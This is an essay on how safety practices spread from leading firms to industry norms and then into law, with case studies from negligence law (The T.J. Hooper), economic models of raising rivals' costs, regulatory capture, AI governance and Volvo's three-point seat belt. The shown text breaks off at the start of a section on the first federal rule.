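# How a leading company's safety practice becomes an industry norm and then law

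## From product to norm to law: the three steps

Governments often regulate safety by requiring something a company already does. A firm adds a new device to its product or sets up a procedure for checking its own work. Competitors adopt it, and some years later a legislature or an agency makes it compulsory for the whole industry. The best-known examples come from cars, but people have described the same sequence in chemicals, food processing, banking and, lately, artificial intelligence. This approach is attractive because, by the time the rule arrives, a company has already shown that products can be made and sold this way. But a government that copies a company's practice may also copy its faults, or give that company an advantage over its rivals.

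The claim has three parts, and any of them can fail.

1. A leading firm adopts the practice. "Leading" means only that it went first; the firm may be small.
2. The practice spreads until most competitors follow it, although no law requires them to. It is then an industry norm.
3. A government writes the practice into a statute, an agency rule or a binding code. This is codification, and it catches the firms that held out.

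*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, describes the last step, from norm to law, in which regulation can "codify and universalize practices adopted by market leaders". According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, hopes that his company's self-imposed limits on releasing powerful models will push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

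The first company to adopt a safety practice bears costs that its rivals avoid. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this problem for an AI laboratory that alone pays for extra documentation and adversarial checks of its safety claims, in a business where speed brings funding, staff and customers. Makers of cars or saws face much the same problem. Even when a practice has spread widely, it is still optional. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI, says that voluntary schemes produce "a floor that binds only the signatories". This gap is serious wherever one careless company can do most of the damage.

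### How a practice spreads

The simplest channel is imitation. After Anthropic published its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar ones, but Meta took 17 months. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* offers that delay as evidence that competitive pressure works slowly and does not reach everyone. Imitation is easy when rivals can see a practice and use it for free. Economists use the term "spillover" for the part of an innovation that competitors can use without paying. Spillovers help a practice spread, but they also weaken the reason to develop it. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) points out that a firm that shares a safety breakthrough bears the development cost while its competitors use the result freely.

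A large buyer can speed up the adoption of a standard by refusing to buy products that don't meet it. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) directs US federal agencies to use standards from private standards bodies in their purchasing as well as their regulation, so a supplier that wants a contract may have to meet a standard that no statute imposes. Tax credits can have a similar effect by steering millions of small buyers towards products that meet the same criteria. When the US government subsidised energy-efficient goods, Arbel writes, Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify. But a buyer has no such influence over a company that does not sell to it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some AI developers put little weight on selling to businesses, or on releasing products at all.

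Insurers can also put pressure on companies by refusing cover or charging more for it. Some have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies, while others sell cover designed for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects that once it is clear who bears the risk, businesses will have a financial reason to prefer AI models that an outside auditor has checked. How well insurers reduce risk has long been disputed. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews cases in which insurers enforced private safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. He also reviews failures, in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. His conclusion is more telling because he works for a company that insures AI. He thinks insurers could make AI developers noticeably safer,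 but probably won't unless a government designs a mandate to make that happen.

Safety ratings are meant to influence ordinary customers. Crash-test scores for cars are the standard example, but they may have little influence if, as *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* argues, car buyers mostly compare price, fuel economy and styling. Official marks of approval may do more by appealing to a firm's pride. The US workplace-safety agency lets sites that meet its voluntary programme's standards fly a flag, and Arbel reports that injury rates at those sites are about 50% below their industries' averages. But safe workplaces are the most likely to apply, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the flag.

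Trade bodies can write a practice down and press their members to follow it. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which, according to Arbel, instilled safety norms before regulators codified them. The case is impressive, but the institute was not the only pressure on operators, who already worked under federal licences and had good reason to fear that a second accident at another company's plant would turn the public against their own.

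Finally, people take their habits with them when they change jobs. Several of the people who built OpenAI's early large language models left to found Anthropic, bringing a concern for safety and the knowledge of how to build such models. Job changes therefore spread everything staff know, including the risky parts.

### Four ways into binding law

A legislature can write the practice into a statute. California did so in 2025, when it required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks like those several of them already had. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill before it passed. Perhaps more often, the legislature sets a general aim and an agency writes the detailed rule. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the federal requirement for seat belts in new cars followed in 1968.

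In incorporation by reference, a legislature or agency names a document that a private body has published, and compliance with that document becomes a legal duty. The *Federal Register Document Drafting Handbook* explains that under federal rules the material has "the force and effect of law", as if the government had printed the full text itself. Building codes often do this. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* discusses the example of ASTM A252, a standard for steel pipe piles from the American Society for Testing and Materials. Healow's *Autonomous Driving, Standard* notes that Washington State's law on fitting seat belts cites minimum requirements that the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted in 1963.

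The Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and to report their reasons when they don't. These standards must come from a body that is open to interested parties, prevents any single interest from dominating, and has fair procedures and an appeals process. Agencies should also consider how widely the market already uses a standard. In effect, the policy directs agencies to look for industry norms and codify them. The European Union has gone further with AI. Its AI Act states duties in general terms and, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes, relies on technical standards and codes of practice that industry helps shape to turn those duties into concrete obligations.

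Awkwardly, a private organisation may then own the words of the law. The National Archives' page *Incorporation by Reference* sends anyone who wants to read such a standard to the organisation that developed it. *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (Hickey, 2025) reports that federal appeals courts gave conflicting answers on the copyright question between 1980 and 2002. In April 2026 another appeals court let a website keep building codes online while the American Society for Testing and Materials sues it, and the judges thought the site's copying was probably fair use (*Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

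The remaining route needs no legislature or agency. Negligence law makes people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and a judge or jury has to decide what reasonable care was. Common practice in the trade is natural evidence of that, which leaves open whether it is conclusive.

### The T.J. Hooper

The classic American answer comes from a shipping case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, headed north from Virginia, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast, in fair weather. A gale hit them off New Jersey the next day, and on 10 March the last barge in each tow sank.

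Four other tugs with similar tows had put into the breakwater on the 8th. The three of their masters who testified had all received radio weather reports. A naval station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios, but these belonged to the masters and neither worked properly; the one on the *Montrose* was home-made. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the forecast. The master of the *Hooper* first said "quite likely", then hedged.

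No statute required these tugs to carry a receiver, but in *The T.J. Hooper* the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found them unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, because they lacked effective ones. He relied on custom, and so turned an industry norm into a legal duty. One witness had said that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and Coxe concluded that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice".

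The tugs' owner appealed and lost, but on different grounds. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, did not accept that there was a general custom. He wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with radios and that the others relied on their crews, if on anything. But he held that the owner was liable even without a custom. Common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the devices available to it, so courts must decide what care requires. An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and nothing else could give the same protection to a tug towing half a mile of barges. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and Hand concluded that they were right and the others too slack.

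The court also found the barges unseaworthy because they leaked and their pumps failed, so the barge company could recover only half its damages from the tugs' owner.

Coxe's version needs all three steps, but Hand's skips the norm, since a single careful firm can be enough to show a court what the rest should have done. Hand also said that even a precaution everyone neglects may be compulsory. This was his most sweeping remark, and it went further than the case required, because some tugs did have radios. Later judges still took it seriously. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which courts now cite alongside Hand's opinion, the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40.

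Negligence has clear drawbacks as a way of making rules, because it operates after the harm, on one defendant at a time, and leaves other firms to work out what the judgment requires of them. But it gives a leading firm's practice some legal weight long before any government codifies it. Arbel argues similarly that AI practices that spread through incentives alone can become the measure of "reasonable care" when somebody later sues.

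### Three kinds of rule

A government in 1932 could have turned the *Hooper* judgment into a regulation in any of three ways. It could have ordered every coastal tug to carry a certain type of radio receiver. This would be a design standard, which specifies the device or method to use. It could have required every tug to be able to receive the Arlington forecast anywhere on its route. This would be a performance standard, which specifies the result and leaves the method open. Or it could have required every owner to write a plan for keeping masters informed about the weather, follow it and show it to inspectors. This would be a process rule, which requires a procedure for managing the risk.

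Real regulations often mix the three kinds of standard, but the distinction matters because each goes wrong in a different way. A design standard is the easiest to take from a leading firm, because the device it describes already exists. It is also easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to look for the radio. But it can lock in a technology. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light-water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts even then did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, partly to leave room for better methods.

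A performance standard, however, needs a measurable result. Where nobody yet knows how to measure safety, a process rule may be the only option, but a company can comply with it by writing a plan that has little substance. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that existing AI regulation mostly takes this form, requiring companies to have some kind of safety policy but setting few substantive standards for its contents.

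### Does the practice come first, or the law?

Many safety researchers think the three-step story gets the causation backwards. In their view, a few firms may experiment with safer products, but most of an industry changes only when government compels it. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* argues this from history. Customers cannot judge hazards they cannot see, such as a car's tendency to roll over or a sedative's effect on a fetus, so companies gain little by removing them. Its strongest example is drug law. Before 1962, an American company could sell a medicine without showing that it worked. Then thalidomide, which doctors abroad had prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children or more, and Congress began to require proof that drugs work. In that account, the law was a response to a disaster rather than to a leading firm's practice.

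Competition may even discourage safety practices. Writing as a member of the New York legislature, Alex Bores argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that when rivals skip safety steps and reach the market first, they punish the firms that behaved reasonably. Governments that accept this argument can act before there is a practice to copy. They can pass a technology-forcing rule, which pushes industry to innovate by demanding a result it cannot yet deliver or does not yet sell.

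The two accounts agree on more than it first appears. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* acknowledges that Volvo had the three-point seat belt years before American law required belts. The two accounts disagree about the middle step, which is how far a practice spreads on its own. Three kinds of evidence bear on that question.

The order of events is one clue to why rivals adopted a practice. Those that adopted it before anyone in government proposed a rule probably had reasons of their own, while those that adopted it afterwards may have been responding to the threat of law, even if the rule was still years away. The relevant date is therefore when the threat first became credible. Healow recounts that air bags were already common in American cars in 1991, when Congress moved to require them, but that the requirement took effect only in 1998. The air bags that carmakers added in between are weak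 evidence of what they would have done unprompted, because everyone knew the deadline. The same difficulty applies to AI. *Two Anthropics*, an analysis of the company's business, observes that similar safety frameworks at rival laboratories do not prove that those laboratories followed Anthropic's example, since shared pressure from regulators could have produced the same convergence.

Another is the share of the market that already complied when the rule came. The law caused most of the adoption if only one product in ten already complied, but little of it if nine in ten did. The share can depend heavily on what is counted, as the tug radios show. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever owned it, and found radios "almost universal", while Hand counted owners who supplied one and found a single line. Neither measured how many of the radios worked. Market share can also mislead because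 a practice that covers nearly all sales may still be missing from the small firms where the danger is greatest.

The last is the wording. A rule that names the leading firm's device, or repeats its thresholds and vocabulary, is good evidence of codification, though sometimes the firm and the government have both borrowed from the same trade body. If the rule demands more than any company was doing, the three-step story does not fit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares six recent US state bills on advanced AI with international frameworks and a model text from Anthropic. It concludes that the modest bills, which mirrored what companies already did, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their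 models down entirely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that duty.

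## Why a company would want its own practice made compulsory

A leading company may favor a rule that requires what it already does, because the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives the example of Whirlpool, an appliance maker that invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought regulation could "be used to their competitive advantage". DuPont faced the same suspicion when it supported a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals after developing substitutes for them.

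### A game between firms and a regulator

Puller, an economist, models rule-making as a game with four steps.

1. A regulator announces a future performance standard for a whole industry, such as a 10% cut in emissions per gallon of petrol. With existing technology the standard may cost more than it is worth.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on research that would make compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator looks at what the firms have achieved and revises the standard, up or down, to whatever level now does society the most good.
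4. The firms learn the final standard and compete for customers.

Because the regulator can change the standard in the third step, firms can influence that decision through the research they do, or fail to do, in the second. A firm that finds a cheap way to comply gives the regulator a reason to tighten the standard, so it may prefer to find nothing. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Analysts have accused carmakers of deliberately holding back research in the 1970s, when slow research helped to delay emission limits for several years. California adopted a requirement for zero-emission vehicles in 1990 and then rolled it back several times, because few vehicles that met it were commercially feasible.

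But a tighter standard also applies to the firm's competitors, and it hurts them most if they lack the new technology, which gives the firm a reason to innovate and show the regulator the results. Which incentive is stronger depends on the industry. A monopolist has no rivals to hurt, so only the ratchet effect remains. In one of Puller's simulations, a monopolist did no research at all, and society got 83% of the gain that ideal regulation would have brought. If the regulator could bind itself in advance to the original standard, the figure rose to 98%. With two firms, it was at least 99% whether or not the regulator could bind itself, because a firm that held back risked letting its rival innovate first and bring about a tighter standard that would hurt it. Puller warns that these results depend on the equations and numbers he chose, so they are better evidence for the direction of the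 effect than for its size.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to make, given what the other is making, and the price falls steadily as their total output rises. Puller gives each firm's profit, before research costs, as:

profit = (a − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)² ÷ 9b

Here *a* is the price at which nobody would buy the product, *b* is the amount by which the price falls for each extra unit sold, and the costs are per unit. If *a* is $100, *b* is $1 and both firms' costs are $10, each firm earns (100 − 20 + 10)² ÷ 9, which is $900.

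Now suppose one firm invents a safety device and the government requires all products to be as safe as the innovator's. The innovator's cost rises to $20. Its rival has to use a less efficient method to comply, which raises the rival's cost to $40. The table compares this with a case in which the rival may use the innovator's design for free.

| | Innovator's cost | Rival's cost | Innovator's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
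|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10 | $10 | $900 | $900 | $40.00 |
| Rule, design kept private | $20 | $40 | $1,111 | $178 | $53.30 |
| Rule, design free to all | $20 | $20 | $711 | $711 | $46.70 |

The rule doubles the innovator's costs but still leaves it $211 better off, because its share of sales rises from half to about 71%. If the design is free, the innovator loses $189.

As long as both firms stay in business, the innovator's profit rises whenever the bracket in the formula gets bigger. Each extra dollar of its own cost reduces the bracket by two dollars, while each extra dollar of its rival's cost increases it by one. The innovator therefore gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. In the example, the innovator's cost rises by $10 and its rival's by $30, which is more than the $20 needed to break even.

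Buyers pay more in both cases. The price in this model is a third of the sum of *a* and the two firms' costs, so every dollar added to either firm's costs raises the price by about 33 cents. With a private design the price rises by $13.30, and half of that comes from the rival's clumsier method, which makes the product no safer. The model leaves out any benefit to the buyers themselves because Puller assumes that the improvement helps other people, as cleaner exhaust does. If buyers valued the device, they would pay more for it, and both firms would do better than in the table.

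The example also assumes that the innovator starts with the same costs as its rival. But a leading firm has often adopted the practice already. If its cost is $20 while its rival's is still $10, it earns only $544 and the rival earns $1,111. A rule that raises the rival's cost to $20 increases the leading firm's profit to $711, even though the design is free. The firm therefore has a reason to ask for a law even if it has no patent or secret to protect. It could also drop the practice and go back to earning $900, so this motive is strongest where the firm has rebuilt its factories or made a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

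### Patents and free copying

A patent can make a rule even more profitable. Suppose the rival's $40 consists of $20 in production costs and a $20 royalty for using the innovator's design. The rival still earns $178 and buyers still pay $53.30, but the innovator collects another $267 in royalties, for a total of $1,378.

Puller describes a real case of this kind. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air-quality regulator its research on making petrol burn more cleanly at fairly low cost. It had applied for a patent six months earlier but did not tell the regulator. That November the regulator adopted a petrol standard that overlapped with the patent claims, and in 1992 Unocal amended its application to match the standard more closely. In January 1995, when other refiners had only about a year and a half left to prepare, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties.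 Courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, alleged that Unocal had deliberately kept the patent application from the regulator. Patents have also complicated proposals to require table saws that stop on contact with skin.

One remedy is for the regulator to require a design only if anyone may copy it. This would lower the price to buyers but give firms less reason to invent the design. In Puller's simulations with two firms, research falls by about three-quarters when 60% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, and it stops altogether at 80%. The regulator then settles for a looser standard.

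A large lead over competitors can also hinder regulation. If compliance would be somewhat harder for the rival than for the leader, the regulator in the model keeps the standard loose to preserve competition, and the leader has almost no reason to innovate. If compliance would be much harder for the rival, the leader innovates a lot and the regulator sets a strict standard even though it drives the rival out, because the cleaner product is worth more than the lost competition. If it would be harder still, the regulator sets no standard. When the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it similarly feared that requiring the more efficient manufacturer's level of efficiency would raise antitrust concerns.

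### Self-regulation that keeps the law away

A company may also adopt a safer practice to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this for pollution. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for compulsory ones, which would require them to inform themselves, find allies and agree on what to ask for. If the firms have already done enough, the further cuts a campaign might win are not worth that effort, and no law follows.

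Firms are most likely to act voluntarily when the threat of consumers organising politically is moderate. They can safely do nothing if organising is very hard, and they may also do nothing if it is very easy, because no amount of restraint they could afford would keep consumers out of politics.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals whose release no US law limited at the time. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and they were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. The statistical method allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. But federal law had also required companies to disclose their releases since 1987, and bad publicity may have shamed some of them into cutting back whether or not they feared regulation. States with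 many conservationists probably also have more customers and managers who dislike pollution. The results therefore fit the theory but do not show that the threat of regulation caused the lower releases.

This kind of self-regulation can benefit both firms and consumers. Under certain assumptions, the firms' voluntary cuts would put consumers in a stronger position if they campaigned, so consumers who still choose not to campaign must be better off. But the voluntary cuts may be further from what is best for society than the cuts a campaign would have won.

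The model also assumes that firms cannot reverse their voluntary cuts. That is reasonable for a company that has rebuilt a factory, but much less so for one that has published a policy. *Beyond Training* observes that the enforcement of voluntary commitments in AI depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. If a promise persuades a legislature to drop a bill, the company can weaken the promise later, when the legislature may have moved on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking the US government for relief from regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation. How much the public benefits from that exchange depends on how long the cooperation lasts.

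Firms that want a law and firms that want to prevent one can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because both adopt the practice before they have to. Their lobbying is a better guide. Firms that want a law will ask the government to impose the practice on their competitors, while the others will cite their own good behaviour as proof that no law is needed.

### A standard that only the leader can meet

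Puller's regulator is honest and wants what is best for society. In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021) assume a policymaker who seeks personal gain instead. The policymaker can force a competitor out of the market by setting a minimum technology standard that only the leading firm meets. The leader then shares its extra profit with the policymaker. In the worked example, shutting out the rival completely would raise the innovator's profit to $1,600 and the price to $60.

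A protected leader that gets far enough ahead no longer needs protection and has no reason to pay for it. The policymaker therefore withdraws protection once the lead grows too large, hoping that the competitor will catch up and make protection valuable again. The leader anticipates this and stops investing in better technology just before it reaches that point. The market ends up with a monopoly whose technology is usually worse than what a permanently protected monopolist would have developed.

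If excluded firms give up for good, the policymaker can no longer threaten the leader with competition, so investment recovers, but the monopoly remains. The model is deliberately simplified, and few safety rules involve anything so close to a bribe. It is still a useful warning that a minimum standard copied from a single company can stop that company from improving as well as keep others out.

### The capture objection

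These models lend support to an old complaint about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

The argument is that a safety rule may be worth millions to one company but only a few dollars a year to each of its customers, so the company hires lobbyists and the customers do nothing. Organised groups can supply the votes and campaign money that legislators need. Agencies depend on legislators for their budgets, so groups that influence the legislature also influence the agencies. Regulators also need technical information that often only the industry has. California's regulator relied on refiners to show which kinds of petrol were affordable,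 so Unocal's research shaped the standard.

A company can want its own practice made compulsory without anyone acting in bad faith. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their illegal sales. In its account, people who sincerely worry about AI safety are the Baptists, and established AI developers are the bootleggers. Competition gives these developers a motive. Prices for generative AI models, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead. Rules that are expensive to follow would slow down newcomers, and entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have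 no lobbyists.

This objection seems especially strong when a leading firm's practice becomes law. The firm designs the practice, supplies the evidence that it works and may suggest the wording of the rule. It can influence small details, such as a threshold or a definition, that determine which competitors bear the cost of complying. Outsiders may not notice, because few understand the technology well enough. An AI developer that drafts its own bill, as Anthropic has done, naturally invites the same suspicion.

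Critics of regulatory capture disagree about the remedy. The R Street Institute wants private bodies, including insurers and voluntary standard-setters, to govern AI instead of the state. It explains why AI companies might want burdensome rules but gives no example of an AI rule that has shut out competitors. It also offers credit-rating agencies as a model of private oversight, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that then collapsed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats AI companies' influence over regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

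### Wansley's reply

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley accepts most of this account of politics but denies that capture is always bad. In *Virtuous Capture* (2015), he suggests using it on purpose. A carbon tax would benefit the public, but the fossil-fuel industry is strong enough to block it. A government could instead subsidise clean-energy companies, which will lobby for the tax as they grow, purely because it would hurt their competitors. They may eventually be strong enough to get it.

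Wansley gives three reasons why an industry that can block the tax may still fail to block the subsidy. Managers and lobbyists tend to care about the next few years, so they neglect a threat that will take decades to grow. An industry that dominates Congress may be weak in some state legislatures, where its opponents can win their first victories. And it takes less influence to win a subsidy for others than to impose a tax on the industry. He applies the same reasoning to air bags and toxic waste, and he considers not only manufacturers but also insurers, who save money when there are fewer accidents.

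Wansley's reply is a good answer to the idea that a rule must be bad if a company profits from it. His example, a carbon tax, would reduce emissions whatever the motives of the people who lobbied for it. But a carbon tax is an easy case, because it rewards anyone who finds a way to emit less. A design standard built around one company's patent is harder to defend. Unocal's petrol was cleaner, so the public gained something from its research, but the regulator might have achieved the same clean air at a lower cost if it had known about the patent. The profit a leading firm would make from a law it asks for is a poor reason to refuse the law, but it does justify having somebody else check the thresholds, definitions and patents.

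### What lobbying records show

Until recently, most evidence about which companies support regulation came from single cases. In one of the best known, Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Smaller competitors fought the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) looked for the same pattern in more than 20,000 lobbying reports filed by American companies.

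The reports rarely make clear which side a company was on, so Macedoni and Weinberger trained software to infer it from the text. The software's classifications matched human judgement in 86–87% of cases. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same capital. The difference was greatest in industries that a few firms dominate. The researchers also considered whether large companies were trying to shape the rules, advertise their quality or improve their reputations, but none of these explained the pattern.

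Macedoni and Weinberger, unlike Puller, point to fixed costs, which are about the same for a large company as for a small one. A $500,000 legal bill can ruin a company with $2 million in revenue but hardly affects a giant. Some small firms close, and the large ones take over their customers. A cost that rises with every unit sold, such as a cigarette tax, gives large companies no such advantage, and Macedoni and Weinberger expect companies of every size to oppose it. Likewise, both firms in the worked example lose when the rule adds $10 to each one's unit cost. Puller's innovator gains because its unit cost rises by less than its rival's.

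The two explanations predict different supporters. A small company with a patent may gain from a design standard, while a large company with no invention may gain from a process rule, since plans, records and audits are mostly fixed costs. A law that requires a small leading firm's own procedure could even hurt that firm, if larger competitors can spread the cost of the paperwork over more sales.

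The lobbying figures should be treated with some caution. In a 2024 version of the study, Macedoni and Weinberger found a far weaker link, in which doubling a company's sales raised the chance of support by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Of the reports the software in that version could classify, it counted about 97% as favoring stricter rules, compared with 79% of those the researchers had sorted by hand, so it probably missed a good deal of opposition. The newer estimate compares companies with similar amounts of capital, which explains some of the difference, but the size of the effect still depends on the method. The 2024 sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares, which include most of the small firms that would suffer according to the theory.

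Large companies do not always support regulation. Among companies of similar size, those with more physical capital and more debt tended to oppose it, presumably because they would have to refit expensive plants. Companies whose main assets are intangible, such as software or patents, were more favourable. On that basis, AI developers might welcome rules more readily than chemical makers, although the big developers now also own or rent many data centres.

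There is less direct evidence on AI. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, the 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in Washington in 2025 were all corporations or their trade groups. Microsoft had 63 lobbyists and Meta 55. These figures do not separate lobbying for a rule from lobbying against it.

Companies can also use a rule against their rivals after it has passed. *Persuasion in the political marketplace* (Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle, 2026) found that the US Environmental Protection Agency was more likely to fine facilities that processed many toxic chemicals, and that this effect was much greater when the owner's competitors were lobbying the agency. A leading firm that complies easily may therefore help to enforce the rule by drawing the regulator's attention to competitors that do not comply.

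## The three-point seat belt

The first American seat belt rule did not require a three-point belt in any seat, and state legislatures influenced it more than Volvo did. This makes the usual account only partly true: that Volvo invented the three-point belt in 1959 and let every other carmaker use the patent for free, and that its rivals copied the belt until governments made it compulsory.

### Belts before Volvo

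Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, dates the first patent for a vehicle seat belt to 1885. Gustave-Désiré Leveau patented a four-point belt in France in 1903, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office. The American carmaker Nash offered factory-fitted lap belts from about 1949, and in 1951 Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven applied for a US patent on a belt with three anchor points.

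Ford tried to sell safety in 1956 with a package called Lifeguard, and Robert McNamara was the executive behind it. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel with flexible spokes and a mirror that shed less glass were standard, while lap belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. The package is remembered as a flop, largely because of a remark attributed to Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The remark is poorly documented, and the safety campaigners Ralph Nader and Joan Claybrook have said the package was extremely popular.

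The door latches in the package spread more easily than the belts, perhaps because customers did not have to choose a latch or remember to use it. Other American carmakers also introduced safer latches in 1955 and 1956. The Society of Automotive Engineers wrote a standard for them in 1962 and nearly doubled the required strength in 1965, and the government essentially adopted that standard for 1968. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that doors came open in 43% of sampled crashes involving cars built before 1956 and in 12% for 1967 and 1968 models.

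### Bohlin's design

In Sweden, the first to press carmakers for seat belts was a customer, the state power company Vattenfall, which had about 1,500 vehicles and a rising number of road accidents among its staff. When it asked its suppliers for belts in the mid-1950s, they showed little interest, arguing that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. So two Vattenfall engineers developed their own belt, a single diagonal strap across the chest, and tested it by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. Vattenfall began fitting the belt in 1956. A surgeon who advised the company knew the new head of Volvo and recommended belts to him, and some Volvos had the Vattenfall belt as standard in 1958.

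Volvo then hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab. In his American patent, *Safety belt*, Bohlin explained that existing belts with a chest strap and a hip strap put much of the load on the back of the seat, which could bend forward or tear loose even in a fairly slow collision. They also pressed down on the wearer's spine. He attached his belt to the car itself at three points, one behind and to the side of the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat. A continuous strap ran from the shoulder point across the chest to a buckle beside the opposite hip, then back across the hips to the floor. The wearer could fasten the chest and hip parts at once.

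A lap belt mainly keeps people from being thrown out of the car. In a head-on crash the upper body still folds over the belt, so the head may hit something, and the strap can ride up and injure the abdomen. Kahane estimates that lap belts reduce front-seat deaths in cars by 27% and three-point belts by 45%. In frontal crashes the figures are 22% and 50%. In the back seats, lap belts had no net effect on deaths in frontal crashes, and people wearing them suffered life-threatening abdominal injuries three times as often as unbelted people.

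Kahane bases these estimates on comparisons between two people in the same car. People who wear belts also tend to drive more carefully, so comparing their death rate with everyone else's would overstate the benefit of belts. In fatal crashes where neither front occupant wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, so the two seats were about equally dangerous. Where only the driver wore a three-point belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died. The ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths fell from 0.98 to 0.49, which suggests that the belt halved the driver's risk of dying.

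### What Volvo gave away

The first car with Bohlin's belt as standard reached a Swedish dealer on 13 August 1959. In a press release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo (2009) described the patent as an "open patent", meaning that anyone could use the design for free. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* also says the company gave the patent to the world. Neither account quotes any licence terms or says when Volvo made the decision. Lemelson-MIT's profile of the inventor, *Nils Bohlin*, dates the decision to around 1963, the year Volvo launched the belt in the United States.

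Volvo applied for patents on the invention and owned the American one, granted in July 1962, so "free" presumably means that it chose not to charge. It could have asked for royalties until 1979, because American patents then lasted 17 years from the grant. By 1979, three-point belts had been compulsory in the front of new American cars for almost six years. It is hard to say how much Volvo gave up, because rivals might have challenged the patent or designed around it. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, since another three-point belt already existed. Bohlin's American patent cites Griswold's.

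Other carmakers were slow to adopt the three-point belt even though the design was free. DPMA reports that more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had some kind of belt by 1961, but according to Vattenfall, its own diagonal belt remained the standard type there until the mid-1960s. Volkswagen made three-point belts standard in 1968, and Audi, BMW and Mercedes apparently did so too. American carmakers instead fitted separate lap and shoulder belts that year. Even without a royalty, a rival still has to pay for the belts and believe that its customers will accept them.

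### The first federal rule

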